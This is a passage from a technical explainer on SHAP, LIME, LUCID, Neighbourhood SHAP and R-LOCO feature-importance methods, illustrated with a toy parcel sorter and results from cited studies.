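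Capital gain had the third-highest mean absolute score, 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a mean of 0.43 but was in the top three for 34%. Capital gain therefore ranks higher, although hours worked is more often one of the main influences on a prediction. If capital gain's scores were zero for everyone outside its 20%, its mean absolute score within that group would be 3.65.

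A second model used data from an American health survey to predict the risk of death. The local scores for red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked high by typical range. Outliers may explain the large range for the red cell count, while the white cell count seems to matter for a larger group of people.

### Newer summaries

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) names the mean absolute value and the mean squared value as the two most common ways to turn SHAP values into global scores. Colour has a mean squared SHAP value of 0.18 in the faulty sorter with the small term everywhere, and 0.05 in the one with the large term for fragile parcels. Squaring narrows the gap, but the more harmful sorter still gets the lower score.

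Whitehouse and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for both averages, which they say nobody had done before. These intervals are for importance in the real relationship between features and target, not in one fitted model. The mean absolute value is harder to handle because the absolute value function has a kink at zero, where the usual approximations fail, so they replace the function with a close, smooth approximation. The intervals help a reader judge whether the difference between two bars is due to chance. They don't show whether a feature's effect depends on context, since even a precisely estimated average may not match any individual case.

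Another choice is whether every case should count equally. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, propose two global scores. The first is the average of a feature's share of the total absolute score within each case. The second adds up the absolute scores over all cases before calculating the shares. Suppose feature A contributes 2 in every case, while feature B contributes 1 in 98% of cases and 100 in the other 2%. B's average share is 35%, but B accounts for 60% of the overall total. The usual SHAP chart corresponds to the second calculation and would put B first.

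Georgiades and Varnava designed these scores for the effects of interventions on real outcomes. Estimating those effects requires causal assumptions that an ordinary SHAP analysis doesn't make. The arithmetic also works for SHAP values, so an analyst could report both shares for each feature.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) combine the mean absolute value with a summary of ranks. They study reward models, which score chatbot answers according to what people prefer, and use SHAP to find which properties of the answers and the data explain how well these models do. They rank groups of related features by absolute SHAP value within each pair of answers, then take the harmonic mean of each group's ranks (the inverse of the average of $1/\text{rank}$).

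The harmonic mean rank gives extra weight to occasional first places. A feature that ranks first in half the cases and tenth in the other half has a harmonic mean rank of 1.8, which is better than that of a feature that always ranks third. If it ranks first in only 2% of cases and tenth in the rest, its harmonic mean rank is 8.5. So a feature that matters in a sizeable minority of cases ranks well, but one that matters very rarely stays near the bottom.

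None of these statistics shows the direction of an effect, and an important feature may not have one overall, like the wind in the model of cyclists. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, show that this can happen even without interactions. A simple case of their example is

$$f = x_1^2 - 1 + x_2,$$

where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.97 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks first. But high and low values of $x_1$ raise the output equally, and a straight line fitted to the output has a slope of 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

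Their remedy is to pick the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, fit a linear regression to the model's output, and print its coefficients next to the importance scores. They also report the share of the output's variance that the regression explains. In the model of wind and cyclists, both coefficients and this share would be 0, so a reader would know that a linear regression describes the model poorly, but not that the effect of the wind depends on the direction of travel. And because features are selected by their average, colour would probably not appear in a table of the three leading features for the fragile parcel sorter.

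Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, also summarise a distribution, but theirs is mainly about differences between models. They refit the model on many random resamples of the data and add up each feature's absolute SHAP values every time. The final score is

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the other totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all of them. In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, of which 10 were informative, a single SHAP run gave the strongest feature a score of zero. With 1,000 refits it came first, and eight of the ten informative features were among the top 12. Ten refits also put eight in the top 12.

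This helps protect against chance rankings. But each total combines all the cases, so RoSHAP can't distinguish a small effect everywhere from a large effect in a few places. It may even penalise the rare effect, because the number of fragile parcels varies between resamples, which makes colour's total less stable.

### Do several rankings help the people who read them?

Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers in 2020 about their use of interpretability tools. All ten used rankings by mean absolute value in their work, for example to check that a model relied on sensible features or to explain the model to colleagues. They knew the average could be problematic, and some pointed out that it doesn't account for rare features with a large influence.

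Seven of the ten then took part in interviews of about an hour each. Four looked at the income model, and three, who regularly worked with medical data, looked at the mortality model. Each participant first saw the usual bar chart and plots of all the local scores. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it. They then answered the same questions while looking at the three additional rankings.

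Five of the seven participants looked for features whose position changed between rankings. One noticed that capital gain ranked high by mean absolute value but lower by frequency in the top three, and attributed the difference to outliers. Another looked into diastolic blood pressure after seeing the frequency ranking, and found a group of patients with readings below 20, which are hardly realistic and probably reflect missing or mistyped values. Three participants, including two of those five, looked for features on which the rankings agreed. The same two described combining the four rankings into one list of features that did well in all of them, which would leave out the features that matter only in some cases.

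Participants became less certain about the model after seeing the other rankings. With the usual chart, they had mostly described the model in terms of three to five leading features. Afterward, one said that they had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is", and another no longer knew which ranking to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for more doubt because the earlier descriptions oversimplified the model. Participants had had the plots of local scores from the start, but hadn't drawn the same conclusions from them.

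The participants' most common objection was the time needed to explore the additional rankings. One said it would be easy to skip them under pressure, which is frequent in industry. The rankings may have taken longer partly because they were new to the participants, but the problem would be worse with thousands of features.

Seven experienced users are too few to estimate how often extra rankings lead to a discovery. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so some discoveries may have come from looking at the same model a second time. The participants also mostly followed the written suggestions about what each ranking was good for. The study shows that developers can use a disagreement between rankings to find suspicious data, but it doesn't show that they understood the model more accurately overall afterwards.

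### Plotting every score

Lundberg and colleagues introduced the plots that those developers saw, to show the size of an effect separately from its frequency. Their summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot, has a row for each feature and a dot in each row for every person. A dot's horizontal position is the person's SHAP value for the feature, and its colour shows whether that person's value for the feature itself is high or low. Dots with similar SHAP values pile up, so the row is thicker where there are more people.

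They drew one for their mortality model, which used 79 features of 14,407 people whom American health researchers had examined in the early 1970s. By 1992, 4,785 of them had died. Age ranked first and sex second. Being a man raised the predicted death rate by about 80% compared with being a woman (about 0.6 on the natural log scale), roughly as much as seven extra years of age.

Blood protein had a short bar in the ordinary chart, but its row in the summary plot had a long tail of dots on the right. These dots all represented people with high blood protein, which sharply raised their predicted risk. Many other medical measurements had similar tails, always pointing towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues explain that an abnormal measurement can mean an early death in many ways, but there are few ways to live abnormally long.

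Such a tail shows that the feature matters a great deal for some people, but not what else those people have in common. To find out, Lundberg and colleagues plotted a single feature's SHAP values against its actual values. A systolic blood pressure of 180 added 0.2 to 0.6 to the logarithm of the predicted death rate, raising the rate by 20% to 80%. Colouring the dots by age showed that age accounted for most of this spread, because high blood pressure raised the predicted rate more for younger people.

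*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that in a beeswarm plot, the dots of a small but clinically important group can get lost among those of the majority. In a study of 333 people, a group of 2% would be about seven dots in each row. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises SHAP charts for using the same red and blue both for positive and negative contributions to the output and for high and low values of a feature. It recommends plotting scores against feature values, or at least removing the colours or reporting the variance of the scores. When SHAP values average to zero, their variance equals their mean squared value.

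The larger difficulty is that nobody will study a thousand scatter plots. Okeson and colleagues note that this is why developers turn to summary statistics. A sensible compromise is to rank the features by both range and mean absolute value, and to plot those that rank much higher by range than by mean absolute value. In the fragile parcel sorter, this would identify colour as a feature to plot.

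### Following the scores over time

An average over a whole dataset also loses the order in which the cases arrived. Lundberg and colleagues kept that order in a simulated deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. Their data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three.

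SHAP values can explain the model's error on each procedure instead of its prediction. A negative value means the feature made the prediction more accurate, and a positive value means the feature made it less accurate. Plotting one feature's values over time shows when it stops helping.

They introduced one fault themselves by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two thirds of the way through the data. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of all procedures. In the plot for room 6, the values clearly moved from negative to positive at the time of the swap.

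They also found two problems that they hadn't planted. The scores for general anaesthesia had a brief spike of error early in the deployment. At one hospital, a broken link between two parts of the electronic record had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. The other problem was a feature marking a treatment for irregular heartbeat, which was helpful at first but slowly became harmful. The hospital had introduced new catheters and specialised staff, so the treatment took less time than it had in the training data. An average over the whole period would have mixed the early benefit with the later harm.

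These examples are good evidence that the method can trace errors to particular inputs when the overall error looks normal. They are weaker evidence that it would work for routine monitoring, because a hospital with 2,185 features would need a rule for deciding which plots to investigate, and many would shift somewhat by chance. The method also needs the true outcome for every case. A hospital knows how long an operation took on the same day, but the mortality model predicts deaths over twenty years, so a fault in its inputs could go unnoticed for much of that time.

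## Do local explanation methods find what the ranking hides?

All the summaries and plots so far are built from SHAP values for single cases, so any flaw in those values affects them too. A local explanation doesn't average over cases, so we might expect it to show which features the model used for the case it explains. We can check this in the parcel sorter because we know its formula. During loading, a parcel's score equals its weight. Size is then an *inactive feature*, meaning the model doesn't use it for that parcel, though it may for others.

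### SHAP values during loading

SHAP reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected score. For a parcel with weight $W$ and size $S$ that arrives during loading, colour never changes the expected scores, which are as follows.

| Known features | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Weight | $W/2$ |
| Size | $S/2$ |
| Mode | 0 |
| Weight and size | $(W+S)/2$ |
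| Weight and mode | $W$ |
| Size and mode | 0 |
| All three | $W$ |

There are six possible orders. In half of them weight comes before the mode and adds $W/2$, and in the other half it comes after the mode and adds $W$. The average is $0.75W$. Size adds $S/2$ when it comes before the mode and nothing when it comes after, for an average of $0.25S$. The mode adds nothing when it comes first (two orders), $W/2$ after weight alone, $-S/2$ after size alone, and $(W-S)/2$ when it comes last (two orders). The SHAP values are therefore

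$$\phi_W = 0.75W, \quad \phi_S = 0.25S, \quad \phi_M = 0.25(W-S), \quad \phi_C = 0.$$

They add up to $W$, the parcel's score. A heavy, small parcel has a score of 1. It gets 0.75 for weight, −0.25 for size and 0.5 for the mode. If it were large, its score would still be 1, but it would get 0.25 for size and 0 for the mode.

Size receives credit during loading, even though the sorter doesn't use it then, because SHAP also averages over cases in which the mode is unknown. In those cases, a large parcel has a higher expected score than a small one. During unloading, the weight and size values swap. Averaged over both modes, the absolute SHAP values are 0.5 each for weight and size, 0.25 for the mode and 0 for colour. These averages are the bars in the global SHAP ranking.

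The credit for size also depends on how often the depot unloads. In the second depot, which loads 80% of the time, size gets $0.1S$ during loading and weight gets $0.9W$. In a depot that loads 20% of the time, size would get $0.4S$ and weight $0.6W$. The local explanations differ even though the sorter treats the parcel identically in all three depots.

### What has been proved about SHAP

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that this happens in a whole class of models. Their theorem covers piecewise linear models that divide the input space into boxes $A_1, \dots, A_m$ and use a separate linear formula in each:

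$$f(x) = \sum_i a_{i,k}\,x_i + b_k \quad \text{for } x \text{ in } A_k.$$

The sorter has two boxes, one for each mode. Many neural networks are also piecewise linear, but their regions don't have to be boxes, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. The theorem also requires the features to be independent.

Some features, like the mode, mark the boundaries between boxes. For any feature $j$ that doesn't, the theorem's formula reduces to

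$$\phi_j(x) = \left(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\right)\sum_{k=1}^m a_{j,k}\,\pi_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability that the case lies in box $k$, given the features revealed before $j$ and averaged over all orders. For size during loading, the only nonzero coefficient is the 1 in the unloading box. That box has a probability of ½ in the orders where the mode is still unknown and 0 in the others, so $\pi_k = 0.25$ and size gets $0.25S$ again. Boundary features have an additional term, because revealing them changes the probabilities.

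The sum includes every box, so a case's explanation can depend on formulas that the model did not use for that case. This is a good reason not to read SHAP values as a list of what the model used.

Amoukou and Brunel also make a stronger claim, that SHAP can give importance to a feature that is both locally and "globally irrelevant". By "globally irrelevant" they mean only that the feature marks no boundary. Weight and size would both be globally irrelevant in this sense, although each decides the score of half of all parcels. A feature that the model uses nowhere has a coefficient of 0 in every box, so the formula gives it 0. This also follows from Shapley's requirement that a player who never contributes gets nothing. So SHAP can credit a feature in states where it doesn't matter because it matters in others, but when features are independent, it gives no credit to a feature that the model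 never uses, such as colour in the original sorter. When features depend on each other, even an unused feature can get credit under the definition of SHAP given earlier, because knowing its value changes what one expects of the features that the model does use.

### How often SHAP and LIME pick the active features

LIME has a similar problem with the sorter. It fits one linear formula to altered versions of a parcel, some of which are in the other mode. Suppose the versions in loading mode make up a share $p$ of the total weighting in the fit, and the weighting treats each feature separately. The best-fitting coefficients during loading are then $p$ for weight and $1-p$ for size. With $p = 2/3$, the coefficient for size is half the coefficient for weight. A narrower definition of "near" brings $p$ closer to 1, but fewer altered parcels then count in the fit.

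Amoukou and Brunel tested both methods on three artificial models with independent features. The simplest adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative, adds $x_3$ and $x_4$ when $x_6$ is positive, and never uses $x_5$. Another switches between sums that contain squares and square roots, and the last switches between products of features. For each case, they took the $k$ features in the active formula, leaving out those that only select the formula, and counted how many were among the $k$ features each method scored highest.

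| Share of active features found | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Global LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In these figures, local explanations usually do worse than a global ranking that is the same for every case, and at best they do barely better. In the model with sums, picking two of the first five features at random would find 40% of the active ones.

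However, SHAP's 41% is hard to reconcile with the theorem. As in the sorter, the exact SHAP values in this model are $0.75x_j$ for an active feature and $0.25x_j$ for an inactive one, so an inactive feature can outrank an active one only if its value is more than three times as large. With values spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the experiment, about 80% of the active features should be in the top two. Amoukou and Brunel report using an exact algorithm and don't explain the gap. Their text also gives the range for SHAP and LIME as 30% to 66%, although the highest figure in their table is 53%. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence than the percentages. SHAP does sometimes rank inactive features above active ones, but in this model that should happen for about one pick in five, rather than the three in five implied by the 41%.

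They also found that LIME's explanations depend heavily on its settings. They trained a random forest on data on 1,000 German loan applicants. When they halved the width that defines which altered cases count as near, a fifth of LIME's coefficients changed sign.

In another example, LIME gave a nonzero score to a feature that Amoukou and Brunel describe as unused for the cases shown. With the coefficients they list, the model doesn't use this feature for any case, so this is a different fault from SHAP's, and a worse one for anyone looking for noise features. It probably occurs because LIME fits its formula to a random sample of altered cases, in which an unused feature can correlate with the output by chance.

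### Replacing one feature in one case

LUCID, the method behind the hourly bicycle scores, avoids SHAP's problem by keeping all the other features known. Wang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{LUCID}_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(\tilde X_j, x_{-j}) - f(x)\right)^2 \,\middle|\, X_{-j} = x_{-j}\right].$$

The analyst draws a replacement for feature $j$ from the values that are plausible given the case's other features, and measures the squared change in output. The sorter's features are independent, so its LUCID scores match the earlier case-level scores: during loading, 2 for weight and 0 for size. Size scores 0 because the mode stays at loading, where replacing size can't change the output.

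The score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{LUCID}_j(x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\left[f(\tilde X_j, x_{-j})\right]}_{\text{dispersion}} + \underbrace{\left(f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde X_j, x_{-j})\right]\right)^2}_{\text{displacement}}.$$

Dispersion is how much the output varies between plausible replacements. Displacement is how far the actual output is from the average output over those replacements. For the weight of a parcel during loading, both parts are 1. Wang and colleagues' switching model outputs $x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and $x_2$ otherwise. In that model, a case that uses $x_1$ has a dispersion of 1 and a displacement of $x_1^2$.

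If the model without the feature is the best possible one, displacement equals the LOCO score for a single case (local LOCO). Local LOCO is therefore 0 when $x_1 = 0$, even though the model outputs only $x_1$. The best model without $x_1$ would have made the same prediction. LUCID gives $x_1$ a score of 1 in that case because a different value would usually have changed the output.

Dispersion and displacement are equal when averaged over all cases, so the global conditional permutation score is twice the LOCO score. In single cases, they can differ enough to change the ranking. In the earlier model, which outputs $x_1$ and adds 20 for the 2% of cases with an extreme $x_2$, the score of 8 for $x_2$ in an ordinary case consists of 7.84 for dispersion and 0.16 for displacement. LUCID and local LOCO, both calculated exactly, rank the two features differently in 67.4% of cases. Local LOCO measures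 how far a prediction is from what it would have been without the feature. Someone who also wants to know how much the prediction depends on recording the feature correctly needs the dispersion too.

An active feature can have a LUCID score of 0. The score is 0 when the other features determine the feature's value exactly. With two identical scales in the depot, each reading leaves only one plausible value for the other, so both would score 0 for every parcel, even those that the sorter handles by weight. The score can also be 0 because only implausible values of the feature would change the output.

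### The switching test

Wang and colleagues used 5,000 cases of the switching model to test whether each method detects when a feature is inactive. LUCID gave $x_1$ a score of exactly 0 whenever $x_3$ was zero or negative. LIME, SHAP, conditional SHAP (which uses plausible replacements) and local LOCO gave it a nonzero score in all of those cases.

The four methods fail for different reasons. LIME's linear formula can't represent an abrupt switch. Both versions of SHAP include orders in which $x_3$ is still unknown. An exact local LOCO score would be 0 here, but LOCO compares the full model with a second model fitted without $x_1$, and the second model makes small errors. More data would reduce those errors, but an exact SHAP value would still be $0.25x_1$.

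LUCID's advantage in this test comes from changing one feature while keeping the others fixed. Ordinary shuffling does the same and was slightly more accurate here, because the features were independent and LUCID's estimates of which values are plausible only added error. Those estimates help when features depend on each other. The table shows the mean squared error of each method's local scores for $x_1$, measured against the exact LUCID scores.

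| | Switching model, independent features | Correlation of 0.9 | Spread of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.449 |
| Ordinary shuffling | 0.008 | 4.431 | 2.065 |
| Method of Borgonovo and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.011 | 2.485 |

### Wrong local scores with the right average

The last column shows the risk of validating a local method by checking its global average. It comes from the earlier model that outputs $x_1$, where $x_1$ has variance $x_2^2$. The correct local score is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$.

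Borgonovo and colleagues' method, which corrected the ranking for the Boston house values, shuffles prediction errors between cases. This in effect assumes that a feature is equally hard to predict everywhere. In this example, the method draws replacements with a variance of 1 for every case, so even with unlimited data its scores would be $x_1^2 + 1$ instead of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$. The global score is still correct, because $x_2^2$ averages 1 and both formulas therefore average 2. But for a case with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$, the method gives 1 instead of 9. When both are 0, it gives 1 although no plausible replacement would change the output.

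Wang and colleagues prove that any method using one replacement distribution for all cases has a mean squared error of at least 2 here. The scores are too high in some cases and too low in others, and these errors cancel in the average. A correct global ranking is therefore no evidence that the local scores behind it are correct.

### Costs and assumptions of LUCID

For every feature, the analyst needs a statistical model of how its whole distribution depends on the other features. Wang and colleagues mainly use DR-BART, which builds such a model from sums of decision trees. For a continuous feature, they keep 2,000 versions of the model, each with 300 trees, to represent the uncertainty. They describe the fitting as computationally intensive, although a fitted model can be reused for many cases. They then draw 1,000 replacement values per case, so the 8,645 bicycle records require more than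 8 million runs of the prediction model for each feature.

Their proof that the estimated scores approach the correct ones assumes independent cases, a bounded loss, and a fairly smooth distribution that depends on relatively few features. Successive hours of bicycle rentals aren't independent, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the paper's main example. The synthetic tests are encouraging, though. LUCID's errors stayed fairly stable when the researchers added up to 20 noise features, while the errors of a method that models all features jointly rose sharply.

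LUCID also gives each score an interval. Across the five synthetic models, the 95% intervals contained the correct score in 93% to 99% of the cases where $x_1$ was active. The intervals reflect uncertainty about which replacements are plausible, but they are calculated for a fixed prediction model, so they can't show whether another model trained on similar data would have used the same features.

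### In defence of SHAP

Size's 0.25 is an error only if a local explanation should credit just the features the model used for that case. Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a different quantity from theirs.

The heavy, small parcel scores 1 during loading, while its average over both modes is 0. The mode matters a lot here, because the same parcel would have scored −1 during unloading, and SHAP attributes 0.5 of the difference from the average to the mode. Size is also relevant to explaining that difference, because a large parcel would have scored 1 in either mode. SHAP values have a sign and add up to the difference. LUCID gives weight a 2 for both heavy and light parcels, so a reader can't tell from it whether the weight raised or lowered the score.

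This defence is convincing for a reader who wants to know why a parcel's score differs from a typical parcel's. It doesn't help a technician who has just learned that the size sensor was broken and wants to know whether this parcel went to the wrong belt. The parcel went to the right belt, but the SHAP value of −0.25 suggests otherwise. A chart of SHAP values should therefore at least state which cases the average comes from.

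### Choosing a closer comparison

One can also change the baseline cases. If the sorter's baseline includes only parcels that arrived during loading, weight gets all of $W$, and size and mode get 0. This removes the credit for size, but it also removes any sign that the mode mattered.

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, developed a gradual version of this idea called Neighbourhood SHAP. They give each comparison case $x^*$ a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the case $x$ that they want to explain:

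$$d(x^* \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x, x^*)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The method measures this distance on the features that are still unknown and otherwise calculates Shapley values as before. With a very large width $\sigma$, the result is ordinary SHAP. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the method ends up comparing the case only with itself, and all the values go to 0.

The table shows what happens to the heavy, small parcel during loading. The left column gives the weighted share of comparison parcels that match it on any given feature. Without the weighting, this share is 50%.

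| Share with the same value | Weight | Size | Mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ordinary SHAP) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

All the values shrink because nearby parcels already have similar scores, but the value for size shrinks fastest, from a third of weight's value to a nineteenth. The mode's value shrinks more slowly than weight's, going from two thirds of it to almost equal, because changing only the mode would turn this parcel's score from 1 to −1, just as changing only the weight would.

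Comparing a case with similar cases instead of the whole dataset can reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP value. In the Boston housing data, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained the predicted house value for an area where 18.76% of residents have what the dataset calls "lower status". Ordinary SHAP gave this percentage a negative value, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width gave it a positive one. The percentage's correlation with house value is −0.76 across all areas, but +0.15 among areas within one percentage point of this one. They found a similar reversal for temperature in a forecast of bicycle rentals on a very warm day. The local correlations are weak, so the sign near a particular case may be partly due to chance.

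Comparing a case only with similar ones can also make it harder to hide an unwanted feature. Ordinary SHAP runs the model on mixtures of two cases, and these mixtures often look unlike real data, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reproduced such an attack with a model of criminal reoffending that used race when the input looked real and an unrelated column when it didn't. Averaged over ten people, Neighbourhood SHAP gave the unrelated column no credit and gave race a larger share than ordinary SHAP did.

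Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend their method as a complement to SHAP. The analyst has to choose a width and a measure of distance, and distances become less meaningful with many features. Where data are sparse, a small width leaves few comparison cases and the values become unstable. The researchers suggest plotting the values over a range of widths, which requires no further model runs. If a value changes sign within that range, the explanation depends on the choice of comparison cases.

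### What one explanation leaves unknown

Even a correct local explanation can fit very different models. Suppose an auditor receives the SHAP values for a heavy, large parcel that arrived during loading: 0.75 for weight, 0.25 for size, and 0 for mode and colour. A model that always computes $0.75W + 0.25S$ has the same SHAP values for this parcel. So the auditor can't tell from these values whether the sorter used size this time or would use it only during unloading.

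The LUCID scores of 2 for weight and 0 for everything else would answer that question. But a sorter that sorts by weight in both modes has the same four scores for this parcel, so the auditor would learn what mattered for this parcel but not what happens during unloading.

The faulty sorter that uses colour for fragile parcels is even harder to catch. For the 98% of parcels that aren't fragile, colour's LUCID score is exactly 0. The fragile flag scores 0.18 for these parcels, because a few of its replacements would switch the colour term on, but this score looks as harmless as the flag's bar did in the global ranking. Someone who reads the explanations of 50 randomly chosen parcels has a 36% chance of seeing no fragile ones. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have to read about 150 explanations. Only about three of those would be for fragile parcels, and the reader would still have to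 work out from them when colour matters.

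## Can each region of the input space have its own ranking?

An auditor who has to read 150 explanations to see three fragile parcels would save time if a program first grouped parcels with similar scores and ranked the features separately for each group. Ideally, each group corresponds to a *region*, a part of the input space where the model uses its features in a similar way. The parcel sorter has two regions, loading and unloading, which we know from its formula. With a neural network or a random forest, an analyst has to find the regions.

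### How R-LOCO works

Amoukou and Brunel propose a method called R-LOCO (regional leave out covariates), which has five steps.

1. Fit a model with all the features, and for each feature another model without it.
2. For every case, calculate how much larger the error is without each feature. These local LOCO scores form a vector with one entry per feature.
3. Cluster the vectors, so that cases with similar scores end up together.
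4. Assign each new case to the cluster whose members have the most similar inputs.
5. Average the vectors in each cluster. The averages are the ranking for that region and the explanation for every case in it.

If the sorter's target is its own output, the earlier LOCO calculation gives the following vectors. Colour scores 0 everywhere.

| Situation | Weight | Size | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading, weight and size agree | 1 | 0 | 0 |
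| Loading, weight and size differ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unloading, weight and size agree | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unloading, weight and size differ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

K-means, a common clustering algorithm, searches for groups that minimize the average squared distance between each member and its group's average. With two groups, it separates loading from unloading, which leaves an average squared distance of 0.25. Grouping the parcels by whether weight and size agree would leave 0.5. The average vectors for weight, size and mode are (1, 0, 0.5) during loading and (0, 1, 0.5) during unloading, while the global vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

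The mode's 0.5 is still an average of zeros and ones. Four groups would separate all four rows of the table, but the fourth step can then fail because parcels with similar scores need not have similar inputs. Amoukou and Brunel measure similarity with either Euclidean distance or Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all features. By Manhattan distance, a heavy, large parcel during loading is on average equally far from the parcels whose weight and size agree and those whose weight and size differ. R-LOCO puts such ties in a separate "undecidable" group. The paper's formula also compares total distances, which would favour small clusters. Using average distances would avoid this.

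Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one box of a piecewise linear model, its scores depend only on the formula for that box. The proof covers only features that don't mark a boundary between boxes, which excludes the mode, whose score of 0.5 during loading also depends on the unloading formula. If a cluster includes cases from another box, the error grows with their share. For example, in a loading cluster where 10% of the parcels are unloading parcels, weight would score 0.9 and size 0.1.

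R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so it works when an analyst can't run the model. However, it relies on newly fitted models as substitutes for the one being studied.

### How well it finds the active features

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on the three synthetic models on which SHAP and LIME had found between 30% and 53% of the active features. They also ran a control version that received the models' true regions and a version that clustered the inputs instead of the scores.

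| Share of active features found | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO with clusters of inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Global LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most of R-LOCO's errors come from the clustering, since the control version made few. The clustering did worst in the model with products, which has four regions. In that model, the scores for the strongest product are on average 27 times those for the weakest, so the clusters probably reflect the strong products and miss the rest.

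Clustering by importance clearly beat clustering by input in the first two models, and the sorter example illustrates why. Two parcels that differ in weight, size and colour have very different inputs, even if the sorter handles them the same way. If weight, size and colour are coded as −1 or +1 and the mode as 0 or 1, K-means on the inputs would split the parcels by weight, size or colour, because each varies more than the mode. Both regions would then contain as many loading as unloading parcels, and their rankings would match the global one.

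The result was similar for the model with sums, which switches formulas when $x_6$ changes sign. Amoukou and Brunel fitted a small decision tree to each set of clusters to describe them in words. The tree for the R-LOCO clusters split first at $x_6 = 0$, while the tree for the input clusters split first on $x_5$, which the model never uses.

Clustering the inputs can work if the groups differ in their input values. In *Forecasting Auxiliary Energy Consumption for Electric Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023) predicted how much energy the heaters of 62 electric trucks use. A single random forest explained 40% of the variance. Separate forests for five K-means clusters of trips explained 74%, and separate forests for groups that experts had defined by truck usage explained 71%. The difference between these two groupings was not statistically significant.

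In synthetic data with a different relationship in each group, Fan and colleagues also found a case where LIME ranked a noise feature first when explaining the single forest, but ranked all three noise features last when explaining the forest for that case's cluster. This is only one example, from data they designed to suit their approach. The cluster's forest is also a different model from the single forest, so a depot can't learn how its existing sorter works by training two new ones.

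The active features in real data are unknown, so Amoukou and Brunel used a masking test on two public datasets, Diabetes and California. For each case, they set the highest-scoring features to zero and recorded how much the model's error grew, then did the same with the lowest-scoring features. A good explanation should produce a large increase in the first test and a small one in the second. On Diabetes, R-LOCO did better than every other method. On California, it was best for the top three features, but a tree-based method by Laberge and colleagues was slightly better when they masked more features. R-LOCO was also best on California at identifying unimportant features. Clustering SHAP values and averaging them within each cluster did no better on Diabetes than ordinary SHAP.

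These results are encouraging but not decisive. Masking, like shuffling, creates unrealistic inputs. For example, setting latitude to zero puts a Californian house on the equator unless the values are standardised first. The test also measures increases in error, which R-LOCO bases its scores on, whereas SHAP divides up the prediction.

### When both regions have the same scores

Amoukou and Brunel give an example where their method fails, $f = x_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x_1)$. This is the earlier model of wind and cyclists, whose two regions are the two directions of travel. If either the wind or the rider's speed is left out, the best prediction is 0, so both features have a local LOCO score of $f^2 = x_2^2$. This holds in both regions because squaring removes the only difference between them.

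They suggest adding the signed differences $f - f_{-j}$ to each vector, which gives $(x_2^2, x_2^2, x_2, x_2)$ for northbound riders and $(x_2^2, x_2^2, -x_2, -x_2)$ for southbound ones. They write that a clustering algorithm can then easily separate the two groups, but it can't when winds in both directions are equally common. A northbound rider with a northward wind of 1 and a southbound rider with a southward wind of 1 both have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1). The clusters would separate riders with a tailwind from riders with a headwind, and each cluster would contain both northbound and southbound riders.

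To separate the regions, the analyst needs to know how a prediction would change if the wind changed. The individual curves of Goldstein and colleagues show this, but a single prediction doesn't.

### Splitting the space by rules

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, use such curves to find regions. Their method, GADGET, first shifts each case's curve so that its average is 0, because a difference in height says nothing about interactions. It then measures how much the curves for feature $j$ differ within a region $A$:

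$$R_j(A) = \sum_{z}\sum_{i \in A}\left(h_j^{(i)}(z) - \bar h_j(z)\right)^2,$$

where $h_j^{(i)}(z)$ is the height of case $i$'s curve at the value $z$, and $\bar h_j(z)$ is the average height in the region. If no feature interacts with $j$, all the curves coincide and the result is 0.

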